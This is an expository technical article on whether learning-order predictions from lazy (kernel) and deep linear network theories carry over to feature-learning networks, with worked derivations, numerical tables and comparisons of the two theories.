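# Do theories of learning order from lazy and linear networks hold in networks that learn features?

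## What does it mean to predict the order in which a network learns?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network rarely learns a whole task at once. For example, a network that learns to name animals in photographs may tell birds from fish long before it tells robins from finches. Its learning order is the sequence in which it fits the different parts of the target function, which is the function that gives the right answer for every input. Theorists can work out this sequence exactly for a few simplified kinds of network, but the simplifications are severe, and it is far from obvious that the results apply to the networks people use.

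Learning order matters to people who want to predict what an AI system will learn, because a system may learn a crude rule early, do well in training by using it, and go wrong wherever the rule doesn't match the intended task. If they could reliably predict the order, they would know before training finished which rule to look for and roughly when.

### One small network

Take a network with two numbers as input, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and $n$ units called neurons. Neuron $i$ has two input weights, which together form an arrow $w_i$ in the plane. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU operation). The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight $a_i$ and adds everything up:

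$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)$$

The number $\alpha$ is an output multiplier. The designer fixes it before training, and training never touches it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses. Here each neuron computes one feature, which is how far the input extends in the direction of $w_i$. If $w_i$ changes direction, the feature changes. Outside such small models the word is hard to define, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists a formal definition among the field's open problems.

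The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, such as the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the right answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. At each step, it computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most exact theories analyse gradient flow, the limit in which the step size goes to zero and the weights follow a smooth curve. Gradient flow is an idealization even when the network itself is not simplified, because practitioners take larger steps on random samples of the data and usually train transformers with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step.

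### Lazy and rich training

The loss of this small network can fall in two ways. In the lazy regime, each weight changes very little, so the arrows stay almost where they started, but these small changes add up to a large change in the output. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the arrows rotate and grow to suit the task.

Simon and colleagues show both with the same network, a 200-neuron "student" of the form above that learns to match the outputs of a three-neuron "teacher" on two-dimensional inputs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's arrows grow a lot and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With $\alpha = 30$, the arrows hardly move, but the loss still drops.

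The demonstration goes back to *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which gave lazy training its name. The student there had 20 neurons, and increasing the spread of its random starting weights, instead of a multiplier, produced the same contrast. The two changes are nearly equivalent for a two-layer network of this kind. Scaling all the starting weights by $c$ scales the output by $c^2$, so as long as the output still starts near zero, the change acts like a multiplier $c^2$ times as large. In a harder version with 100 inputs, the student's error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at the error of a model with fixed features.

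A network with two weights shows why the multiplier has this effect. The network is $f(x) = \alpha\, a\, w\, x$, it starts from $a = 1$ and $w = 0$, and its target is $x$, so training ends when $\alpha a w = 1$. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - w^2$ at its initial value of 1, and these two equations determine the final weights. With $\alpha = 30$, the product $aw$ only has to reach 1/30, so $a$ ends at about 1.0006 and $w$ at about 0.033. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the product has to reach 10, so the weights move much further, to about 3.24 and 3.08.

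The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another, is proportional to $a^2 + w^2$ in this example. It grows by 0.2 per cent at $\alpha = 30$ and twentyfold at $\alpha = 0.1$. Chizat and colleagues proved a general version of this result for smooth models whose output starts at zero. As the multiplier $\alpha$ grows, the distance the weights move over a fixed stretch of suitably rescaled training time shrinks like $1/\alpha$, while the change in the output does not shrink.

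### Why the scaling of the weights decides what a very wide network does

Modern networks are wide, so it matters which regime a network enters as its width $n$ grows. Suppose the designer divides the sum over neurons by $\sqrt{n}$, as is usual to keep a sum of random terms from growing with $n$. The gradient for each neuron's weights then carries a factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. One step moves each neuron by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and changes its contribution to the output by about $1/n$, and over $n$ neurons these changes add up to order one. The output can therefore reach its target while each neuron moves by a vanishing amount, which is lazy training. If the designer instead divides by $n$ and raises the learning rate so that the output keeps changing at the same pace, each neuron has to move by an amount that does not vanish as $n$ grows. This is rich training, and its drawback is that the output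 starts near zero.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that, at infinite width, every stable and nontrivial scaling in a broad family gives either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) places these two limits at the ends of one scale. A training step changes the hidden features by an amount that scales as $n^r$, where $n$ is the width and $r$ runs from 0 at the kernel end to 1/2 at the "maximal update" end. The hidden features themselves have size $\sqrt{n}$, so their relative change scales as $n^{r-1/2}$, which shrinks to zero as the width grows unless $r = 1/2$. At finite width, behaviour changes smoothly along the scale, and a real network may be anywhere on it.

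The default starting weights in common software don't correspond to any point on Karkada's scale. He found that an image network with those defaults diverged once it was wide enough, though he had to use ten times the learning rate of his other experiments to see this at practical widths. He takes the network's stability at moderate widths as a hint that ordinary networks behave much like those at the rich end.

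Older results on image networks support the same conclusion. Chizat and colleagues made two standard architectures seven or eight times as wide and trained them in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The lazy networks classified 61.7 and 56.7 per cent of test images correctly, against 89.7 and 91.0 per cent for the same networks under ordinary training. Part of that gap comes from optimization, since the lazy networks classified only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent of their training images correctly. The rich regime may not cover all current practice, however. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 suggesting that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, stays close to the lazy regime.

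### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

A theory may assume that the network is *linear in the data*. Deep linear networks satisfy this assumption because they consist of several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, $f(x) = W_L \cdots W_1 x$. They can represent only linear relations between input and output. But the weights multiply one another, so the output is not linear in the weights, and training can follow a complicated path. The two-weight network above is the smallest example.

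Kernel theories instead assume that the network is *linear in the parameters*. They describe the lazy regime by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. This approximation can be highly nonlinear in $x$, but its NTK stays fixed throughout training because it is linear in the weights.

*Small initialization* means that the weights begin close to zero, whatever the form of the network. The loss then tends to fall in a staircase, with long plateaus between sudden drops, as training passes near one saddle point of the loss after another (saddle-to-saddle dynamics). This is a stricter condition than being in the rich regime. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) put the cases on a single scale for the size of the starting weights in two-layer networks. Very large values give kernel behaviour, a value of 1 gives the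 rich regime of the wide-network theories, and values far below 1 give the staircase. A network can therefore learn features without its loss falling in a staircase, so evidence of feature learning does not establish that a small-initialization theory describes the network.

Nor does "linear" mean "lazy". The two-weight network is linear in $x$ at both settings of the multiplier and lazy at only one of them. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks exactly and found the whole range between the regimes. What moves a network along that range, in their solution, is the balance between the starting weights of the two layers. With balanced layers and small starting weights, each part of the task follows an S-shaped curve and the strongest part comes first. As either layer comes to dominate, the curves turn exponential and the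 network learns all parts at one common rate. The architecture and the data have not changed, and yet the learning order has disappeared. (Their solution assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction; unequal inputs can bring an order back.)

The same work shows that the overall size of the starting weights, though commonly used to infer the regime, is an unreliable guide. A linear network with small but unbalanced weights can still train lazily. *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that in nonlinear networks an imbalance can produce either regime. Dominé and colleagues found that linear networks of some shapes start lazy and turn rich partway through training. It is therefore safer to measure how far a particular network's NTK changes during training before applying one of these theories to it.

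### What a prediction commits to

Predictions about learning order come in different strengths. Kunin and colleagues, for example, set out to predict the order, timing and magnitude of the drops in loss, which is far more than naming the part that comes first. Suppose a task has three parts, A, B and C:

| Prediction | What someone might claim before the run |
|---|---|
| What comes first | The network fits A before anything else |
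| The full order | A, then B, then C |
| The timing | A drops in at step 1,000, B at 4,000, C at 9,000 |
| The size of each drop | A removes 60 per cent of the loss, B 30, C 10 |

A random guess at which of three parts is learned first is right one time in three, and a random guess at the full order is right one time in six. With ten parts, the chances are one in ten and about one in 3.6 million, so a correct full order can be strong evidence against chance. It may still be weak evidence for a particular theory, because two theories can predict the same order for different reasons. Such theories are easier to distinguish by when each part is learned and how much the loss drops.

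Timing is also harder to predict than order. Under gradient flow, the learning rate only rescales time, so a prediction in the theory's time units has to be converted into training steps. In the simplest case that Kunin and colleagues treat, the time before a neuron becomes active grows logarithmically as its initial weights shrink. As those weights approach zero, this time goes to infinity, and the theory has to rescale time so that the drops in loss happen at finite times. The predicted order can therefore be correct even when the predicted times are far off.

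In lazy training, the loss may fall smoothly, without separate drops, while the parts improve together at different speeds. Defining an order then requires a convention, such as ranking the parts by when each is half fitted. The size of each drop no longer has a clear meaning.

### Forecasts and later explanations

A forecast uses only what is available before the run: the architecture, the data, the loss, and the learning rule with its starting weights. Simon and colleagues consider it a great advantage of the field that all of these are explicit and that researchers can record every weight during training. An explanation fitted afterwards can use anything the run revealed, including which parts of the task to look for. Choosing those parts after seeing the result is especially risky because it lets an analyst make almost any run look orderly.

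Many results combine an explanation of something already known with a new prediction. Kunin and colleagues applied their theory to networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Other researchers had already found, by analyzing trained networks, that they solve such problems with Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies. The theory added the rule that networks learn the frequencies with the largest coefficients first. Training a network on a different target could refute that rule.

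A forecast can be made without an explanation. For example, researchers fit simple curves, known as scaling laws, to the loss of small models and extend them to larger ones. These curves give the total loss but not which parts of the task account for it, and Simon and colleagues note that nobody can yet derive their exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. Other predictions use measurements from early in a run, such as the NTK after the first few hundred steps. These can be useful in practice, but they forecast only what happens after the measurement.

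## What order do the linear and kernel theories predict, and where do they disagree?

For deep linear networks and lazy networks, theorists can calculate the predicted learning order exactly from the data, the architecture and the starting weights. They split the task into modes, which are components that the network learns independently, and solve one equation for each. But the linear and kernel theories split the task differently, and the speed of learning depends on different quantities in their equations.

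### The two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, analysed the network $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. Because the network is linear, only two summaries of the data affect its training: the input correlations $\Sigma_x$, which are the average of $xx^\top$, and the input-output correlations $\Sigma_{yx}$, the average of $yx^\top$. With the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the weights follow

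$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right)W_1^\top .$$

The bracket is the part of the input-output relation that the network has not yet learned. Each layer's change is this remainder multiplied by the other layer's weights, so when both layers start with small weights, both learn slowly at first.

Saxe and colleagues made these coupled equations solvable in three steps. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so that $\Sigma_x$ drops out. They then wrote the input-output correlations as a sum of modes (the singular value decomposition),

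$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_i s_i\, p_i q_i^\top ,$$

where mode $i$ links an input direction $q_i$ to an output direction $p_i$ with strength $s_i$. Finally, they chose starting weights that already line up with these directions, so that each mode has its own path through the hidden layer. Call the weight on the first half of a path $a$ and the weight on the second half $b$. The matrix equations then reduce to a pair of equations for each mode,

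$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The product $u = ab$ is how much of the mode the network has learned. By the product rule, $du/dt = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$. If the two halves of the path start equal, they stay equal, so $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u).$$

To solve this equation, put everything that contains $u$ on one side and integrate from the starting value $u_0$:

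$$t = \int_{u_0}^{u} \frac{du'}{2u'(s-u')} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)} .$$

At the halfway point $u = s/2$, the factors $u$ and $s-u$ cancel, which leaves the half-learning time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/u_0 - 1)}{2s} .$$

Solving for $u$ as a function of $t$ gives an S-shaped curve. While $u$ is tiny, $s - u$ hardly changes and $u$ grows exponentially at rate $2s$, but it stays near zero for a long time because it starts so small. Once $u$ is a sizeable fraction of $s$, it rises quickly, then slows as $s - u$ shrinks.

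The strength $s$ appears in the denominator of the half-learning time and also inside a logarithm, where it matters much less. Stronger modes therefore come first. For three modes that all start at $u_0 = 0.001$, the formulas give:

| Strength of the mode | Half-learning time | Time from 10 to 90 per cent | Share of the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 19% |
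| 1 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 5% |

When the strongest mode is half learned, the middle one has reached only 3 per cent of its final value and the weakest 0.8 per cent. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of each drop in loss. If the modes start a thousand times smaller, they are half learned later, at times 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91, but each takes just as long as before to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value, which gives the loss curve its staircase shape.

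A network with a single weight matrix can represent exactly the same functions as the two-layer network, but its modes follow $du/dt = s - u$. Starting from zero, every mode therefore reaches half its final strength at time $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever $s$ is. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) states that such a network learns essentially all modes at the same time. The learning order in the two-layer network comes from multiplying the layers, which makes $u$ a factor in its own growth rate, so a mode with a small head start pulls further and further ahead.

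A third layer doesn't change the order. With equal weights along each path, the equation becomes $du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(s-u)$, and modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 are half learned at times of about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1. The weakest mode takes 3.9 times as long as the strongest, up from 3.3 with two layers. Simon and colleagues cite results in which greater depth, smaller starting weights, noisier training batches and a penalty on large weights each strengthen this bias toward strong modes.

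### Why strong modes are often broad distinctions

The 2018 paper used the solution to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before fine ones. A variant of its example shows what determines a category's strength. Suppose a network must list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item is a separate input, so the inputs are effectively whitened.

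The singular value decomposition of this small table gives four modes. The mode shared by all the items has strength $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the mode separating animals from plants has strength $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and the modes separating canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1. A broad distinction is stronger because it accounts for more entries in the table. Starting from $u_0 = 0.001$, the half-learning times are 1.49, 2.15, 3.45 and 3.45.

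The staggered learning times also produce a temporary error. After the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but before it can separate the canary from the salmon, it partly associates flying with all animals. Its output for "a salmon can fly" climbs to about 0.38 near time 2.6, then falls back to zero. A single-layer network that starts from zero never makes this error, because all its modes grow in step and their contributions to that output cancel. Saxe and colleagues proved that every output of a single-layer network moves steadily towards its correct value. Researchers can therefore look for this kind of temporary error as a sign of staggered learning, without measuring the modes.

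### The lazy network

In the lazy regime the NTK $K(x, x')$ stays fixed. Write $r(x) = f(x) - f^*(x)$ for the error at input $x$, where $f^*$ is the target. Gradient flow moves the weights in proportion to the error on every training input, and the kernel gives the effect of each of those moves on the output at $x$. With unlimited data, adding up the effects gives

$$\frac{d\,r(x)}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[K(x,x')\,r(x')\right].$$

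An error at one input therefore affects the output at many others. Some shapes of error nevertheless keep their form as they shrink. These are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, functions $\phi_i$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\right] = \sigma_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

with some number $\sigma_i$, the eigenvalue. Any error is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients $c_i$. Put that sum into the equation for the error, and each coefficient obeys $dc_i/dt = -\sigma_i c_i$, so

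$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-\sigma_i t}.$$

Each part $i$ of the error shrinks fastest at the start, with no plateau, and halves in time $\ln 2/\sigma_i$. The target sets the starting coefficients $c_i(0)$ but does not affect the eigenvalues. If one part of the target becomes ten times as large, the network still learns half of it in the same time.

The tendency to learn parts with large eigenvalues first is spectral bias. Calling it a bias towards simple functions requires a further argument about which functions have large eigenvalues, and the clearest case is a wide two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie on a circle. Its random starting arrows favour no direction, so the kernel depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between two inputs. The formula in Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, gives

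$$K(\varphi) = \frac{3(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi}{2\pi}, \qquad 0 \le \varphi \le \pi .$$

Averaging a wave around the circle against a kernel of this kind returns the same wave, multiplied by a constant, so the waves are the eigenfunctions. The kernel is a broad bump. A slow wave keeps the same sign across most of the bump and survives the averaging, whereas the crests and troughs of a fast wave largely cancel. Working out the integrals gives:

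| Waves per turn | Eigenvalue | Half-time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 0.507 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0 | never |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 73 |
| 5 | 0 | never |
| 6 | 0.0034 | 204 |

The zeros come from a limit of this architecture. Since $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$, the network's output is a linear function plus a function that takes equal values at opposite points. Waves with three or five crests per turn can't be written as such a sum, so this network can't learn them in any regime unless its neurons have an adjustable constant.

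On a sphere in more dimensions, spherical harmonics replace waves. These are polynomials in the coordinates, sorted by degree, so "simple" here means low degree. Cao and colleagues derived lower bounds on the eigenvalues for uniformly spread inputs. When the dimension $d$ of the sphere is much larger than the degree $k$, the bound for even $k$ shrinks like $d^{-(k-1)}$. If the true eigenvalues shrink as their bounds do, a degree-4 part takes about $d^2$ times as long to learn as a degree-2 part, a much larger gap than any in the linear example above.

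One experiment used a network with 4,096 hidden neurons, 1,000 training examples and ten input coordinates. The target was a sum of polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 4, and the network fitted them in that order. It kept this order even when the higher-degree parts were made larger, a result that distinctively matches the kernel theory. Further tests used three uneven input distributions, for which spherical harmonics are no longer the exact eigenfunctions, and the network still learned low degrees relatively faster. Exact eigenfunctions therefore seem unnecessary for the rough order, at least when the distribution isn't too far from uniform.

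### Real networks with limited data

The exponential law above assumes infinite width and infinite data. For finite two-layer networks, Cao and colleagues proved that, with enough width and enough examples, the training error along the leading eigenfunctions falls at least as fast as the law predicts, down to a small floor. This upper bound can't establish a learning order, because it doesn't rule out that the network also learns the other components early.

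*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) filled much of this gap by bounding the distance between a finite network and the ideal kernel solution. While that distance is small, the network cannot learn the slow parts much sooner than the ideal solution does. The bound covers the whole input distribution, not just the training examples, and applies to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. Earlier results of this type usually required the width to grow as a high power of the number of examples, but here the width can grow at the same rate as the number of examples.

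The guarantee holds only up to a chosen stopping time $T$. For an error tolerance $\epsilon$, it requires a width of about $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and about $T^2/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Learning an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\sigma$ takes a time of about $1/\sigma$. When Bowman and Montúfar account for the errors that build up by then, the required width rises to $\sigma^{-8}/\epsilon^2$ and the number of examples to $\sigma^{-6}/\epsilon^2$. An eigenvalue ten times smaller therefore multiplies the required width by a hundred million. These conditions are sufficient, and a network may follow the kernel order with far less width and data, but the theorem is informative mainly about the first few eigenfunctions.

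That may still cover much of early training. Bowman and Montúfar measured the NTK of two small image networks before training and found a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. Their proof requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and it does not cover kernels that adapt to the target later in training.

### Two inputs that reverse the order

Whitened inputs hide half of the disagreement between the two theories, because they give every linear mode the same kernel eigenvalue. The simplest example without whitening has two uncorrelated inputs with mean zero. Input 1 has variance 4 and input 2 has variance 1. The network has two outputs, and the targets are

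$$y_1 = 0.2\,x_1, \qquad y_2 = 2\,x_2 .$$

So input 1 varies a lot but has little effect on its output, while input 2 varies less and has a large effect.

For a lazy linear network, the kernel is $x\cdot x'$, up to a constant that changes only the unit of time. Its eigenfunctions are the two inputs themselves, and its eigenvalues are their variances. If $u$ is the learned coefficient, $c$ the correct one and $v$ the variance, then

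$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(c - u), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{v}.$$

The half-times are 0.17 for input 1 and 0.69 for input 2, so the network learns input 1 first.

For the two-layer linear network with small, balanced weights, the calculation of Saxe and colleagues still works, because the directions in which the inputs vary are also the directions that the task uses. An appendix to the 2013 paper covers this case. The strength of a mode is now $s = vc$, the covariance of the input with its output, and the equation for its learned coefficient becomes

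$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2v\,u\,(c - u), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(c/u_0 - 1)}{2vc}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, the half-times are 3.31 for input 1 and 1.90 for input 2. The order has reversed, although the two networks see the same data and end up computing the same function. (Only the order within each network is meaningful, because the unit of time in the lazy network is arbitrary.)

Small changes to the task remove the conflict:

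| Variances | Coefficients | Lazy half-times | Small-weight half-times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.2 and 2 | 0.17 and 0.69 | 3.31 and 1.90 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.17 and 0.69 | 0.86 and 3.45 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 2 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 13.2 and 1.90 |

In the middle row the theories agree, since the input that varies more also has the larger covariance with its output. Many natural tasks may be like this. In such tasks, both theories predict that a network learns the dominant pattern in its data first, so observing this can't decide between them. An experiment to distinguish them needs a feature that varies a lot in the inputs but matters little to the target, or the reverse.

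It also has to measure the parts separately, because someone who watched only the total loss would conclude that input 2 came first in both networks. When the lazy network has half learned input 1, it has learned only 16 per cent of input 2. But its progress on input 2 has removed about ten times as much loss as its progress on input 1, because input 2 accounts for 96 per cent of the loss at the start.

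### Why the orders differ

Both equations are cases of a single one. For a two-layer linear path with weights $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(a^2 + b^2)\,(c - u),$$

and $v(a^2+b^2)$ is the kernel eigenvalue of that input at that moment. In lazy training $a^2 + b^2$ hardly moves and is the same for both inputs, so only the variance distinguishes them. The architecture and the distribution of inputs settle the order before anyone specifies the target. With small balanced weights, $a^2 + b^2$ equals $2u$, which begins near zero and has to grow. It grows at a rate of about $2vc$, and that is how the target's coefficient enters.

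*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) states the resulting rule for a simpler network with one path per input: the network learns the inputs most correlated with the target first. The rule is exact only in the limit of tiny starting weights. If the coefficient of input 1 were 0.45 instead of 0.2, its covariance with its output would be 1.8, still below the 2 of input 2, but its half-time would be shorter, at 1.70 compared with 1.90. The shared starting value of 0.001 is a larger fraction of 0.45 than of 2, so input 1 has to grow by a smaller factor. When covariances are close, the order can therefore depend on the starting weights as well as on the data.

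The balance between the layers decides which of the two orders appears. Gradient flow keeps $\delta = a^2 - b^2$ constant, and since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = \delta^2 + 4u^2$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4u^2}\;(c - u).$$

Let both paths start with $b = 0$ and the same $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$ the half-times for inputs 1 and 2 are 0.17 and 0.48. This is the lazy order, though input 2 is already faster than the fixed-kernel half-time of 0.69 because its kernel eigenvalue grows during training. At $\delta = 0.01$ the half-times are 2.72 and 1.67, so input 2 is learned first. The order switches near $\delta = 0.13$. This agrees with the exact solution of Dominé and colleagues. A network can therefore keep the lazy order after its kernel has begun to change noticeably.

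### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption | Theory | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Both | Makes the push on the output proportional to the remaining error |
| Gradient flow | Both | Replaces steps with a differential equation in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient (sign descent breaks this) |
| No nonlinearity | Linear | Lets two correlation matrices stand in for the whole dataset |
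| Whitened inputs, or inputs that vary along the task's own directions | Linear | Lets one set of directions simplify both matrices |
| Starting weights aligned with the modes | Linear | Keeps the modes from competing for hidden neurons |
| Balanced layers | Linear | Turns $a^2+b^2$ into $2u$, which produces the S-shaped curve |
| Small starting weights | Linear | Creates the long wait, which separates the modes in time |
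| At least as many hidden neurons as modes | Linear | Gives every mode a path |
| Features that stay fixed | Kernel | Keeps the eigenfunctions and their rates constant |
| Output of zero at the start | Kernel | Makes the initial error equal in size to the target itself |
| Very large width and many examples | Kernel | Removes the randomness of the starting weights and of the sample |
| Inputs spread evenly over a sphere, fully connected network | Kernel, for the low-degree result | Makes the eigenfunctions polynomials sorted by degree |

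Some of these assumptions, such as alignment, make the mathematics tractable but aren't essential to the order. When the weights in both layers are tiny, the product $W_2W_1$ is negligible and the weights grow fastest along the strongest mode, so an unaligned network tends to align itself. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights on a task with 32 inputs arranged in a hierarchy. The learning curves stayed close to the exact solution, with some delay from competition between modes. Experiments must determine how small the weights need to be.

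If the hidden layer has too few neurons to learn every mode, the network still learns modes in the same order but stops early. With $N$ hidden neurons, the only stable end point contains just the $N$ strongest modes.

The condition on the input directions is harder to satisfy, because the directions in which data vary need not be the ones that matter for a task. Saxe and colleagues found that the condition holds approximately on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Where it fails, the modes no longer evolve independently, and the simple formula for the half-learning time does not apply.

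The predicted learning order depends on whether the theory assumes fixed features or balanced small weights. In the two-input example, switching assumptions reverses the predicted order, even though the data and the final function stay the same.

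## Does the kernel order survive once features start to change?

The kernel theory's half-time, $\ln 2/\sigma_i$, assumes that the eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ keeps its starting value until the network has learned part $i$. In a network that learns features, the kernel changes during training, and the effect on the order depends on how it changes. If every eigenvalue grows by the same factor, the network learns everything faster but in the same order. If some grow more than others, the order can change. If the eigenfunctions themselves change, the error in one part begins to affect how the network learns another, and the parts no longer have separate half-times.

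### The kernel after one gradient step

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated exactly how one gradient step changes each layer's feature kernel in a very wide deep linear network. For two inputs, this kernel is the product of a neuron's responses to them, averaged over the layer's neurons. It is simpler than the NTK, and it governs learning when new output weights are trained on top of the frozen layer.

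Before training, every layer has the same feature kernel as the raw inputs, $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'/D$, where $D$ is the number of input coordinates. Write $K$ for the matrix of these values over $n$ training examples and $y$ for the list of their targets. After one step of size $\eta$, the kernel of layer $\ell$ is

$$K + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K y y^\top K, \qquad d_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

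Each entry of $Ky$ corresponds to one input and sums all the targets, weighted by how similar their inputs are to that input. The new term therefore raises the similarity of two inputs if both resemble examples whose targets have the same sign. The depth factor $d_\ell$ is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers. Later layers change more because the features they receive from earlier layers change as well as their own weights, and these changes partly reinforce each other.

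The two-input example from the previous section shows what this can do to the order. Give the network a single output with target $y = 0.2\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$, where the inputs again have variances 4 and 1. Take one step of size 1, freeze layer 3, and train new output weights from zero by gradient flow:

| Event | Time with the original inputs | Time with layer 3 after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 half learned | 0.17 | 0.004 |
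| Input 2 half learned | 0.69 | 0.026 |
| Input 1 within 10 per cent of its final value for good | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Input 2 within 10 per cent of its final value for good | 2.30 | 0.42 |

Input 1 is still half learned first, but it now settles last. Its coefficient rises past the correct value of 0.2 to 0.49, then falls back. The new term in the kernel couples the two inputs in the ratio 0.8 to 2, the ratio of their covariances with the target, so learning input 2 also raises the coefficient of input 1. The original kernel gives the same order by both measures, but after one step the order depends on whether we compare when the inputs are half learned or when they settle.

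Both columns end at the same function. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved a related result for ridge regression, which fits the training data while penalizing large weights. Ridge regression on the new kernel gives the old predictor multiplied by a number that is the same for every input. This number is at least 1, and it equals 1 when there is no penalty. So one step changes the path of later training but not the relative sizes of ridge regression's predictions.

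The rescaling can still reduce the error on new data, because it partly undoes the penalty's shrinking of the predictor. But if the inputs vary equally in every direction (isotropic inputs), no combination of step size, depth and penalty beats the original features with a well-chosen penalty. The same is true if one input direction has extra variance but the target does not depend on it.

When the target does depend on that direction, there can be an advantage. Suppose there are a fifth as many examples as input coordinates, and the direction has ten units of variance beyond the usual one. Their theorem then guarantees an advantage when the squared alignment between direction and target, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. There may also be an advantage outside that range. The effect disappears in high dimensions unless $\eta^2\ell^3$ is comparable to $D$, so the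 step has to be large or the layer deep.

### A kernel that turns before the loss falls

When training starts from small weights, the kernel can change a great deal over many steps while the loss hardly changes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) called this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* and derived it for linear networks with whitened inputs and one output.

In a two-layer network, the weights turn toward the target direction in a time of about $1/s$, where $s$ is the strength of the mode. This time does not depend on the size of the starting weights. The loss falls only at a time of about $\ln(s/u_0)/s$, where $u_0$ is the small starting value of the mode. With $s = 1$ and $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, the kernel turns at about time 1 and the loss falls at about time 14. By then the NTK is proportional to

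$$x^\top\left(I + \beta\beta^\top\right)x',$$

where $\beta$ is a unit vector in the target direction. The eigenvalue for the target direction is now twice that of every other direction. With $L$ weight matrices it is $L$ times as large. From then on the kernel grows only in overall size, so the final network is the one that kernel regression with the final NTK would give.

With whitened inputs, a forecast from the initial kernel doesn't rank any direction ahead of another. A kernel measured late in the plateau would rank the target direction first, before the loss had visibly dropped.

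With several modes the separation in time becomes harder to get. The kernel has to align with the weakest mode before the network learns the strongest, which in a two-layer network requires

$$\frac{1}{s_{\min}} \ll \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/u_0)}{s_{\max}} .$$

For strengths 4 and 1 and the earlier starting value of 0.001, the right side is only about twice the left. Making it ten times the left would take a starting value of about $10^{-17}$. In networks with three or more layers, as the starting weights shrink, the time to align and the time to learn grow at the same rate, so smaller weights don't help in the same way. In simulations, alignment still came first.

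Atanasov and colleagues found the effect in nonlinear networks too. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The overlap between the NTK and the targets settled around time 50, before the loss started to fall around time 300. Kernel regression with the final NTK matched the trained network's predictions well, but regression with the initial NTK did not. The kernel of a residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened photographs also finished aligning before it grew.

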